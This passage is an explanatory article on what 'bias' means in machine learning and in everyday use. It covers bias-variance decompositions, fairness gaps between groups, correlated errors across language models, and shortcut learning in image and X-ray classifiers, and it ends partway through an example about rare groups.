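# Bias in machine learning: repeated misclassification and the reflection of human stereotypes

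## Learning from examples and the meanings of "bias"

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. To an engineer, "bias" can mean an error that such a program makes repeatedly on new cases. In ordinary speech it means prejudice, so a "biased" hiring program is one that treats women or older applicants, for example, unfairly. A mistake can fit one or both descriptions. The difference affects how to respond, since a recurring error looks like an engineering problem, while prejudice raises questions about the people and institutions that the examples came from. Kate Crawford (2021), in *Atlas of AI*, argues that bias is a feature of classification itself, although the industry has treated it as a bug to fix.

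### How a program learns to sort

Programmers use examples when they cannot write down the rule. In the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that people recognise objects effortlessly but cannot list the rules they rely on. A programmer therefore gives the computer many pictures labelled with the right answers, hoping it will pick up the patterns that separate one kind of object from another.

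The same method works on job applications. Suppose a company has kept 1,000 old applications, each marked "interview" or "reject" by its recruiters. It gives 800 of them to a learning program. These 800 are the training set, the examples the program learns from. The recruiters' mark on each application is its label, the answer the program learns to predict. The program looks for features that tend to go with one label or the other, such as a degree, years of experience or a particular word, and combines them into a model. A model that assigns each input to one of a set of categories is a classifier. A classifier may have two categories, like this one, or thousands, like some that sort photographs.

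A computer could easily memorise the 800 answers, but that would be useless to the company, which wants help with applications that nobody has read yet. The program needs to apply what it learned from the training set to examples outside it, which is called generalisation. According to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, this requires enough examples to reveal subtle patterns, enough variety to cover the forms that new cases may take, and reliable labels.

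To find out how well the classifier generalises, the company runs it on the 200 applications it held back and compares the output with the recruiters' notes. Say the recruiters had marked 50 of these "interview" and 150 "reject". The classifier marks 10 of the 50 "reject" and 20 of the 150 "interview". The 20 are false positives and the 10 are false negatives. "Positive" means only the category that the classifier is meant to detect, which in a medical program might be a tumour. The classifier has made 30 mistakes in 200, a test error of 15 per cent.

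A test error of 15 per cent does not show how the mistakes are distributed between groups. If 25 of the 50 applicants whom the recruiters wanted were women, and 9 of the 10 false negatives were women, the classifier rejected 36 per cent of the wanted women and 4 per cent of the wanted men. The test error would be the same if the false negatives were split evenly. Test error also does not measure whether the recruiters were right. It counts disagreements with the labels, so if the recruiters rejected an applicant out of prejudice and the classifier rejected the same applicant, the result counts as correct.

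### From a slanted line to a prejudice

"Bias" came into English from the French *biais* and first meant a slant. The earliest English quotation in the Oxford English Dictionary dates from 1530 and concerns hose, according to *Our slant on 'bias'* (2017), a Grammarphobia language column that draws on the dictionary's evidence. The geometrical sense follows in 1551, when Robert Record used "Bias line" for the diagonal of a square figure. Crawford dates this sense to the fourteenth century, about two hundred years earlier. She dates the sense of "undue prejudice" to the sixteenth century, which agrees with the dictionary.

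The game of bowls probably supplied the link. Players roll a bowl towards a small target, the jack, and the bowl is made lopsided so that it runs in a curve. This lopsidedness is called its bias, and Aronson, in *A Word About Evidence*, derives all the other modern meanings from it. The dictionary's first example from bowls is from 1570, which is too close to the other quotations to prove the order, since by 1571 George Buchanan was already applying the word to the natural inclinations of Mary, Queen of Scots. The image is still a good one, because a bowler with a steady hand who ignores the bias will miss on the same side every time because of the bowl, not the throw.

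In law, bias still means prejudice. Crawford describes it as a preconceived opinion, as opposed to a decision made by weighing the facts of a case impartially.

### Errors that lean one way

Statisticians began using the word "bias" around 1900, without its suggestion of ill will. According to MacTutor's *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (B)*, A. L. Bowley wrote in 1897 of biased and unbiased errors, where unbiased errors average out to zero. The Oxford dictionary's first statistical example, from 1900, is about dice on which fives and sixes came up too often.

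The modern definition concerns estimators, which are procedures for calculating an unknown quantity from a sample. An estimator is biased if its average result, over all the samples one might draw, differs from the true value. Alan Dix's glossary entry on *statistical bias* uses the example of estimating adults' average height from a hundred randomly chosen people. One sample may be unusually tall or short, but the average over all such samples equals the true average, so the procedure is unbiased. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give an example of a biased procedure, in which delivery estimates are consistently a few hours too early, an error that can arise without anyone being prejudiced.

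"Biased" can also describe a sample. In 1911, G. U. Yule used "biased sample" for one that would not, even in the long run, draw equally on the groups in the original material. A hundred members of a basketball club are a biased sample of adults, and their average height will be greater than that of adults in general. A fair sample can still give a biased estimate. If the first centimetre is missing from the tape measure, everyone will measure a centimetre too tall, and measuring more people will not correct the error.

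Crawford's history conflates two statistical senses of bias. She gives only the sampling sense from statistics, a systematic difference between sample and population, and says that machine learning took its understanding of bias from there. But she then defines bias in machine learning as a "systematic or consistently reproduced classification error" on new examples, which is closer to Bowley's definition. An unrepresentative training set can cause such an error, but so can faulty measurement or a rule of the wrong form. In a learner, statistical bias is the part of the error that recurs across training sets of the same kind, and variance is the part that changes from one training set to another.

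### Why a learner needs some bias

Computer scientists also use "bias" for something that every learner needs and that is not a kind of error. In 1980 Tom Mitchell defined it as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another, other than strict consistency with the training examples. It is now usually called inductive bias. Crawford's endnote for the sampling sense nevertheless cites Mitchell's paper. *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms* (Dietterich and Kong, 1995) separates Mitchell's sense from the statistical one and repeats the argument that no learner can do without inductive bias. A learner with no bias must keep every possible rule that fits the training examples, and together those rules predict every outcome equally for a new example.

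Training examples alone cannot determine the right answer for a kind of case they don't include. If each job application is reduced to three yes-or-no facts (a degree, five years' experience, and a referral from an employee), there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of application. A rule assigns "interview" or "reject" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the training set covers five of the eight kinds, 2³ = 8 rules agree with all five labels, one for each way of filling in the three missing answers. For each unseen kind, four of those rules give "interview" and four give "reject". The examples rule out 248 rules but favor neither answer for the unseen kinds. The same would be true with thirty facts and a million examples, for any kind of application not among them.

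The learner can label unseen kinds of applicant only by favouring some rules over others. It might consider only rules that use a single fact. Suppose that in the training set everyone with five years' experience got an interview and nobody else did, and that neither the degree nor the referral fits the labels. Only the experience rule then fits, and it labels all three unseen kinds. Dietterich and Kong call such a restriction an absolute bias. A relative bias favours some rules without excluding the others. For example, some widely used programs try short rules before long ones and stop as soon as a short one fits.

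Either kind of bias can be a false assumption. If the company also interviews inexperienced people who have both a degree and a referral, no rule about a single fact can describe its practice. The learner will keep rejecting those applicants even after training on many of them. The assumption that made learning possible then produces a statistical bias that more data of the same kind will not remove.

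Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, make a related point for lawyers, who tend to hear the word as an accusation. An autocorrect program has to lean towards "the" and away from "teh", or it would be worthless. They ask the reader to imagine a gambler who secretly plays with a die weighted to land on six, and then a class whose teacher has offered better grades for rolling sixes by any means, and whose pupils build an identical die. The lean is the same in both, but only the gambler cheats anyone. So a tendency in a system's output does not show by itself that the system is unfair; one also has to know what people use it for and what they have agreed to. (The same writers mention a purely technical "bias" in neural networks, a number inside the model that helps to set a threshold. It has no bearing on fairness disputes beyond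 adding to the confusion.)

### Bias in human judgement

People also rely on rules that usually work, and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman based their account of cognitive biases on this fact. Their opening example, which doesn't involve prejudice, is that we judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This is usually accurate, but it makes us overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman argued that judgements of probability go wrong in the same way. People judge by how typical an instance seems of its class, by how easily examples come to mind, or by adjusting from a number at hand. These shortcuts take little effort and are generally effective, but they lead to errors that Tversky and Kahneman called "systematic and predictable". A cognitive bias in this sense is similar to the one-fact learner's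 mistake.

Implicit bias again concerns social groups. The idea grew out of research on implicit cognition, in which traces of past experience affect how a person performs (Greenwald and Banaji, *Implicit Social Cognition*). The Kirwan Institute's 2013 review describes implicit biases as attitudes and stereotypes that people cannot access through introspection. For example, a recruiter may sincerely believe in equal treatment and still mark down applications from women. The review also quotes a neutral definition of bias in general, as a "displacement of people's responses along a continuum of possible judgments", which is close to the sense in which a lawn bowl or a tape measure can be biased.

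An implicit bias is social because of its content, which is often a stereotype. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald and the legal scholar Linda Hamilton Krieger define a stereotype as an "association between a social group or category and a trait". *Implicit Bias*, a recent legal text that quotes them, gives the example of vegetarians and health-mindedness, and adds that this association would not be a stereotype if all vegetarians really were health-minded. A stereotype, then, is not true of every member of the group. Stereotypes also belong to a culture more than to any one person, so a fuller definition is a widely shared belief that members of a social group have certain traits or roles, such as the belief that nurses are women or that old people cannot use computers.

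Abeba Birhane, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, warns that tests of implicit bias in people can mislead when researchers apply them uncritically to algorithms. A classifier has no avowed principles for its behaviour to contradict, but researchers can observe social bias, a pattern in a model's outputs that treats or depicts social groups in line with a stereotype or prejudice.

### The same mistake under two descriptions

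Birhane's entry defines algorithmic bias broadly enough to include both unjust and merely inaccurate results. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan largely avoid using the word "bias" for social disparities because different disciplines understand it differently. Emory and Grossman propose that discriminatory bias is one kind of statistical bias.

The second half of that is clearly right, as the early delivery estimates show. Whether the first half is right depends on what one measures the error against. A classifier that perfectly reproduces the notes of prejudiced recruiters makes no errors when measured against its labels, so it has no statistical bias, but it still discriminates. It is wrong only by some other standard, such as who would have done the job well, which the company may never have recorded for the people it turned away.

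When a model keeps making the same mistake about people, the cause may be a technical fault, human prejudice that the model has copied, or both. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished in 1996 between bias that computer systems take over from existing institutions, bias that results from technical constraints, and bias that arises only in use. The output alone rarely shows which kind is present. A classifier that repeatedly rejects qualified women may have been trained on too few examples of them, or on the decisions of recruiters who also rejected them. Adding more applications from women might correct the first problem, but it would make the second worse if the same recruiters supplied the labels.

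## Bias as an error a learner keeps making

Crawford defines bias as a "consistently reproduced" error but does not specify what has to change between repetitions. Suppose a company's classifier wrongly rejects an applicant called Ben. If the company runs the same classifier on his application again, it will reject him again, because a trained classifier normally gives the same output for the same input. If that counted as reproducing the error, every mistake would be a bias. Statistical bias and variance differ in what happens when the training set changes. If the learner would have accepted Ben after training on most other samples, his rejection is due to variance, because the company happened to have an unlucky sample.

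In 2000 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos defined this distinction precisely in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*. He starts from the optimal prediction for an example, the answer that would be wrong least often. Usually this is the right label, but if recruiters labeled identical applications differently, it is the most common label. A classifier that always gave the optimal prediction would still sometimes disagree with the recruiters, and those unavoidable errors are noise.

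The main prediction is the answer the learner gives most often across training sets. Bias, written B, is 0 if the main prediction matches the optimal one and 1 if it doesn't. Variance, written V, is the fraction of training sets that lead to an answer other than the main prediction. A learner that rejected every applicant, whatever its training set, would have no variance, but its bias would be 1 on every applicant who deserved an interview.

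### Ann and Ben

Suppose the company could draw ten samples of past applications and train a classifier on each. Ann and Ben both deserve an interview, and there is no noise. Nine of the ten classifiers reject Ann. Her main prediction is therefore "reject", which is wrong, so B = 1. One classifier in ten departs from it, so V = 0.1. Four of the ten reject Ben. His main prediction is "interview", which is right, so B = 0 and V = 0.4. With two categories and no noise, the expected error on an example is

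B + (1 − 2B)V

For Ben this is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, and for Ann it is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

Variance increases the error for Ben but reduces it for Ann, whose main prediction is wrong. When there are only two possible answers, a classifier that departs from a wrong main prediction must be right, so Ann is classified correctly only when the training set is unusual. Domingos uses this to explain why some very unstable learners do well in practice, even with little data. Instability's benefit to people like Ann partly offsets its harm to people like Ben. The benefit shrinks as the number of categories grows, because a classifier that departs from one wrong answer may give another.

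Noise in the labels similarly lowers some expected errors and raises others. Suppose recruiters labelled 80 per cent of applications identical to Ann's "interview" and the other 20 per cent "reject". Her expected error would fall from 0.9 to 0.74, because a classifier that wrongly rejects such applications would sometimes match the label by chance. If the same were true of applications like Ben's, his expected error would rise from 0.4 to 0.44.

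None of this happens when a program predicts a number, such as a salary, and its error is the squared distance from the truth. The main prediction is then the average of the predictions, and the expected error is the sum of noise, bias and variance. Bias here has its usual statistical meaning, that an estimator's average result is off. Researchers had to devise new definitions to apply the idea to categories, and they have not settled on one. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (2012) uses a definition by Ron Kohavi and David Wolpert, in which bias depends on how far the learner's average guess is from the target. If a right answer counts as 0 and a wrong one as 1, Ben's average is 0.4. Its square, 0.16, is bias, and the other 0.24 of his error is variance. For Ann the figures are 0.81 and 0.09.

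Ben suffers some bias under Kohavi and Wolpert's definition and none under Domingos's, though the total error is the same. Domingos's definition shows clearly which way the learner leans, but it has a sharp cutoff. An applicant counts as a victim of bias if 51 classifiers in 100 misjudge them, and not if 49 do.

In practice, a company has only one training set. To create more, researchers use the bootstrap, which draws examples at random from the original set, putting each back after drawing it. Some examples then appear several times in a new set and others not at all. For the experiments in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, Domingos made 100 such sets from each of 30 datasets. He also assumed that there was no noise, because noise is very hard to estimate. Under this assumption, if a recruiter gave an application an unusual label, a learner that consistently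 gives the sensible answer will appear biased. The bootstrap also draws every new set from the same original sample, so each new set will lack whatever that sample lacked.

### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose the company now tests its ten classifiers on ten older and ten younger applicants. All ten classifiers misjudge the same three older applicants and get the other seven right. Three of the ten classifiers misjudge each younger applicant, but which three varies from one applicant to the next. Both groups have an error rate of 30 per cent, so an auditor who compared error rates would find no difference, even though the error is all bias for the older applicants and all variance for the younger ones.

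If the company takes a majority vote of the ten classifiers, the error for younger applicants drops to zero, because seven of the ten classify each of them correctly. The error for older applicants stays at 30 per cent, because all ten misclassify the same three people. Voting among classifiers trained on bootstrap samples is a standard method called bagging, introduced by the statistician Leo Breiman. It helps only with examples that the learner already classifies correctly more often than not, or those where B = 0 in Domingos's terms.

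A vote among classifiers can also do harm. With 101 classifiers trained on separate samples, Ben's chance of rejection would fall from 40 per cent to about 2 per cent, but Ann's would rise from 90 per cent to virtually 100 per cent. She would lose nearly all of her 10 per cent chance of acceptance, which depended on a classifier being trained on an unusual sample.

The difference also matters when applicants can apply to other companies. If those companies use the same method but train on their own samples, a younger applicant wrongly rejected by one company has a good chance at the next, but the three older applicants will get the same decision nearly everywhere.

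### Underfitting and overfitting

Crawford adds that a model with high bias and low variance "may be underfitting", meaning that it misses significant features of the data. A model with high variance and low bias may be overfitting, or following its training data so closely that it picks up noise. The earlier learner that could use only one fact about each applicant was underfitting. A learner that overfits might base its predictions partly on typeface because three successful applicants in its training set used the same one, and with another training set it would have relied on a different coincidence.

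This is a fair rule of thumb, and Crawford is right to say "may". Strictly speaking, a single trained model has neither bias nor variance, because it gives each applicant only one answer. Both are properties of the learning procedure and the way of choosing training sets. If one classifier rejected both Ann and Ben, nobody could tell by inspecting it that her rejection was typical and his was a fluke.

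Underfitting is only one cause of bias. A highly flexible learner can fit every training example and still repeat the same mistake if all its training sets share a gap or a faulty measurement. Domingos's definitions cover this case because they apply to any scheme for selecting training sets. An engineer who took bias to mean underfitting would respond with a more flexible model, which would fit the faulty data better.

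The rule of thumb comes from an old trade-off. Domingos wrote in 2000 that more powerful learners reduce bias but increase variance, so the best balance depends on the application. Large neural networks do not fit this pattern well. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 language models with up to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and found that bias and variance both fell as the models grew. The evidence is indirect, because they measured variance between repeated answers from one model and did not retrain it. But it suggests that developers can sometimes reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

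### Why one group gets more errors than another

The same split can be applied to the gap in error between two groups, as Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, showed. They proved that the expected gap equals

|(N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂)|

where N, B and V are the contributions of noise, bias and variance to each group's average error. The differences can cancel. For the older and younger applicants above, the gap is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, even though the company is failing the two groups in different ways.

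Each kind of difference needs a different remedy. A difference in bias means the chosen type of rule suits one group better than the other, as a rule about unbroken years of employment might suit men better than women. The developer should then try a more flexible type. A difference in variance often arises because the training set has fewer examples of one group, and collecting more of them should help. A difference in noise means the recorded facts predict the outcome less well for one group. More examples of the same kind will not change that, so the developer has to record something new about each person. Chen and colleagues proved that when noise differs between groups, a model without such new information can close the gap only by adding bias or variance for somebody. They therefore object to methods that equalise error rates by adjusting a finished model. In medicine, for example,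 it is hard to defend making predictions worse for one set of patients to match another.

Chen and colleagues tried the analysis on US census records of 32,561 people, training a model to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45 per cent of the women who earned more than that and 39 per cent of the men. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap between these error rates shrank by 40 per cent, so variance had caused much of it. By extending the curve, they estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Using one of their methods, they estimated the unavoidable error at 10 to 19 per cent for men and 4 to 7 per cent for women, which suggests that noise also contributes to the differences between the groups.

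They then looked for the people on whom the model did worst. Among executives and managers, it missed 41 per cent of high-earning women but only 16 per cent of high-earning men. In all other occupations the figures were much closer, at 54 and 46 per cent. One possible reason is that the census data explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case a finer breakdown of managerial jobs might help.

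Chen and colleagues used the notes that staff wrote during the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict which of 25,879 patients would die in hospital. The model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3 per cent of the data, even though white patients made up 71 per cent. Having more examples of a group therefore does not guarantee a lower error for it. Among cancer patients, the error ranged from 12 to 30 per cent between ethnic groups, which suggests that a hospital might collect more records of these patients or measure something new about them. In a third test, on the ratings in book reviews, the error was larger for books by women, and more reviews of books by the less represented gender might have removed the gap.

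The method can't divide a gap as neatly as the formula does. Variance is fairly easy to estimate by resampling, but telling bias from noise requires assumptions about the data that nobody can fully check. Chen and colleagues also set aside whether the labels were fair, so a model that perfectly copied the decisions of prejudiced recruiters would pass their test.

### How much measured unfairness is variance

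In most fairness studies, researchers train a few models, choose one and compare its error rates between groups. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, argue that this often leads to mistaking variance for a stable pattern. They trained several million models on standard fairness datasets. For each task, they typically made 101 bootstrap training sets and repeated the process with ten different train/test splits.

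For each person in the test data, they calculated self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree. Ann's ten classifiers form 45 pairs, of which 36 agree, so her self-consistency is 0.8. For Ben, 21 pairs agree, giving 0.47, close to the minimum. Self-consistency does not depend on which answer is right. Ann's classifiers agree with each other more often than Ben's do, even though nine of the ten are wrong about her.

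One of the datasets was COMPAS, which contains records of US defendants and is often used to test models that predict who will reoffend. Self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half the people in it and about 0.5 for nearly a quarter. For that quarter, the prediction was effectively a coin toss that depended on which examples were in the training set.

Cooper and colleagues then combined the models by majority vote and had the system give no answer when self-consistency was below 0.75. On COMPAS, the gap in false positives between white and non-white defendants was 2 to 3 percentage points, much smaller than many earlier studies had reported. The gap already averaged about 2 points across the individual models before any voting, because their large differences in error rates between the two groups mostly averaged out. The same happened in almost every task, without any technique designed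 to improve fairness.

The census income data were one of two exceptions. There, the gap in false negatives between men and women was 6.3 points for the average model and still 4.1 after voting and abstaining. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that more data would reduce the gap in that dataset but not close it. Voting can also widen a gap. In New York mortgage records from 2017, it lowered false negatives both for Hispanic or Latino applicants and for everyone else, but one version of the method helped everyone else more, so the gap grew from 0.7 to 2.2 points.

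These results are a good reason to distrust claims of systematic unfairness based on one or two models, but a weaker reason to think that people are being treated fairly. A court or a bank uses one model, not the average of a hundred. If that model happens to be harsher on one group, its members are harmed even if a model trained on different data would have treated them better. Cooper and colleagues themselves regard arbitrary decisions as a form of unfairness that the field has largely overlooked.

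Abstaining also leaves the harder cases for a human to decide, perhaps with no better information. With a threshold of 0.75, simple voting would leave almost half of the people in COMPAS without a prediction. In the census data, the system abstained more often on men than on women. The models' error on the people it left out was close to 40 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the average model on everybody.

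### Asking one language model many times

Retraining a large language model a hundred times would be far too expensive. But unlike an ordinary classifier, a fixed language model can give different answers to the same question, because the program that produces the text usually picks each word partly at random. Hägele and colleagues used this variation to split the model's errors into bias, which recurs when they ask again, and variance, which changes from one answer to the next.

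This reclassifies some errors from variance to bias. Suppose a company asks a language model ten times whether to interview Ben, and the model rejects him every time because of an accident in its training data. Domingos would count the error as variance, since most training sets would have led to the right answer. Hägele and colleagues would count it as bias, since it recurs for as long as the company uses that model. Their definition is closer to what a user experiences and to the ordinary meaning of Crawford's "consistently reproduced".

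Researchers studied whether more capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by behaving erratically, which would appear as variance. They collected at least 30 answers per question from models released in 2025, on tasks that included science questions and software repairs. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The difficulty of the questions did not fully explain this, because when the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer answers were more erratic, though about equally accurate. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones variance made up as large a share of their error as it did for smaller models, or a larger one.

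Averaging helps here as it helped Ben. When Hägele and colleagues combined several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to the same science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change.

How much it helps to ask a model the same question again depends on the task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested about 15 small models on rough estimates of quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model to the same question had a correlation of about 0.91, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. About nine-tenths of the variation in error was therefore tied to the question and recurred each time, so asking again could remove only the remaining tenth.

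### Different models, the same mistakes

Consulting another company's model may not help a user escape the first model's bias, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard and 42 per cent on the other. Random choice among the wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time on the first and 13 per cent on the second.

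Models from the same company agreed more often. Accurate models also shared more of their errors than inaccurate ones did, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, they share a larger fraction of their remaining errors.

Part of this agreement comes from the questions. A wrong option can tempt anyone, so random choice is a low baseline. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, often because one option was attractive. Comparison with people suggests that the models also share errors for other reasons. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually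 0.1 to 0.3.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how often two models are both wrong from how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues' percentages measure the second. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to interview someone, two models that are both wrong always make the same mistake, so only how often both are wrong matters.

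When models tend to be wrong on the same items, a vote among them gains little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their judgements with the majority view of 100 people. In the main test, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. On these tests and on the Colombian law questions, the best single model roughly matched or clearly beat the vote.

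| Test | Models voting | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation, AlphaNLI (Kohli) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the law questions, but the others outvoted it too often. When every model is wrong, no method of choosing between their answers can help. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. That was more than twice what he had expected from the correlations between pairs of models. A mixed group of models still did better than repeated answers from one model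 of similar quality. Adding models helps when they fail on different questions, but simply adding more does not ensure that.

Employers whose models share errors could misjudge the same job applicant repeatedly. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the figure does not measure error.

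The result also depends on how the market works. In a second simulation, each firm had one place to fill and applicants could choose between offers. Counting only those who found jobs, applicants on average got employers they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the applicants it favoured had more offers to choose from.

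## Systematic errors from shortcuts and missing data

Retraining does not correct a mistake when every training set from the same source leads to it. The examples may share a coincidental feature that the model learns as the rule, or they may include so few cases of one kind that errors on them hardly affect the total. Both faults can occur without prejudice, and an engineer can describe them without mentioning society. Such a description omits little when the images are of wolves or are X-rays. Photographs of faces are harder to describe this way because somebody chose whose faces to collect.

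### Wolves in the snow

For *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

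Snow is a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the label in the training set but isn't part of what the label means. A rule about muzzles and a rule about snow might fit the 20 photographs equally well, and the labels don't show which one the researchers intended. A large white area is also easier to detect than the shape of a muzzle. In Domingos's terms, a husky on snow has B = 1, since nearly any classifier trained on photographs picked this way will classify it as a wolf.

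The researchers then showed ten of the program's answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. Ten students trusted the program, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of a picture had influenced the program's answer, only 3 still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The test was staged, although the story is often retold as an accident in a real wolf detector. Because it was staged and the group was small, it doesn't show how common shortcuts are, but it suggests that even trained people can miss one when they see only a program's answers and whether they are right.

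### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe a shortcut that nobody had introduced deliberately. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's hospital network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones, so a program that could tell the hospitals apart could predict the diagnosis fairly well without examining the lungs.

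A network trained to identify which of the two hospitals an image came from was correct for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from each. One clue was the metal marker that technicians put in the corner of the image, which varies between hospitals.

The researchers scored each detector by how often it ranked a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Guesswork scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Ranking the NIH and Mount Sinai images by hospital alone scored 0.861, because about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the combined collection came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the other images came from the NIH. A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from them, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, which it had not been trained on.

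Networks trained on images from one hospital did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital, but worse at the other large hospital. Pooling the two collections added data but also introduced a new coincidental correlation that the network could use. Gathering more examples from more places can therefore make a network less reliable if rates of the disease differ between those places.

Detectors for COVID-19 had a similar problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. The researchers had expected a collection from a single region to be safer, but models trained on one still did well on held-out images from it and badly on images from elsewhere. Held-out images share whatever coincidences the training images have, so the test error that developers normally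 report hardly reveals a model's use of shortcuts.

A patient with pneumonia at a hospital where the disease is rare might get a falsely low score, partly because of where the X-ray was taken. This error would harm patients repeatedly, even though nobody involved holds an unfavourable belief about them. The hospital's own staff may never have noticed the clue that the network used.

### Counting legs from memory

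Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can make a related mistake. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to draw 91 well-known animals and then add a leg to each, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They asked five leading models of the time how many legs each animal had, using neutral wording to avoid suggesting an answer.

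All five models scored 100 per cent on unaltered pictures. On pictures of animals with an extra leg, their average accuracy was 1.01 per cent for birds and 2.50 per cent for mammals. Other tests used shoe logos with an added stripe, flags with a star missing, chessboards short of a piece and other altered patterns. Average accuracy across all seven kinds of picture was 17.05 per cent.

A model that couldn't count would make varied errors. To check for this, Vo and colleagues recorded in advance the answer that common knowledge would suggest for each picture, such as three stripes for an Adidas shoe. The models gave that answer 75.70 per cent of the time. Printing the brand's name on the picture lowered counting accuracy by another 2 to 6 points, while blanking out the background raised it by about 21. The familiar setting seems to prompt the remembered answer. As the models reasoned for longer,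 their accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to around 40 per cent and then declined.

Newer models do better on the same pictures but still often give the familiar answer instead of the correct one. In a retest for *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), GPT-4.1 got none of the altered game boards right and gave the familiar answer for 97.6 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 got 35.7 per cent right and gave the familiar answer for 56.5 per cent. On logos, accuracy rose from 12.1 per cent with GPT-4.1 to 33.1 per cent with GPT-5.2.

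*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) used a different set of pictures. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3 per cent on the originals to 46.7 per cent on altered versions, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7 to 46.6 per cent. Since both models also missed more than a fifth of the originals, some of their failures on altered pictures must be ordinary misreading. Counting was again among the hardest tasks. Showing the original next to the altered picture partly helped many models but made one, Gemma 3 12B, 8 points less accurate.

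Unlike the snow error, the leg-count error starts from a true generalization, since chickens have two legs and a model that assumes so will be right about almost every chicken. The model errs when it applies this generalization to an individual that visibly doesn't fit. Stereotyping has the same form, which is one reason why engineers and the public can both call such an error "bias" and feel understood. But miscounting a chicken's legs has no social content, because the error doesn't come from a belief about a group of people in the training data and leaves no such group worse off.

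### When a rare group hardly counts

Most learning algorithms choose the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on average over the training set. Because every example has the same weight, a group with few examples has little influence on the choice.

Suppose a passport office trains a program to check whether the eyes in a photograph are open. The training set has 900 photographs of people without glasses and 100 of people with them. Training could produce either a rule that works very well unless glasses reflect the light, or a rule that is slightly worse for most people but still works when there are reflections.

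| Rule | Mistakes on 900 without glasses | Mistakes on 100 with glasses | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores reflections | 9 (1%) | 30 (30%) | 39 |
| Copes with reflections | 45 (5%) | 5 (5%) | 50 |

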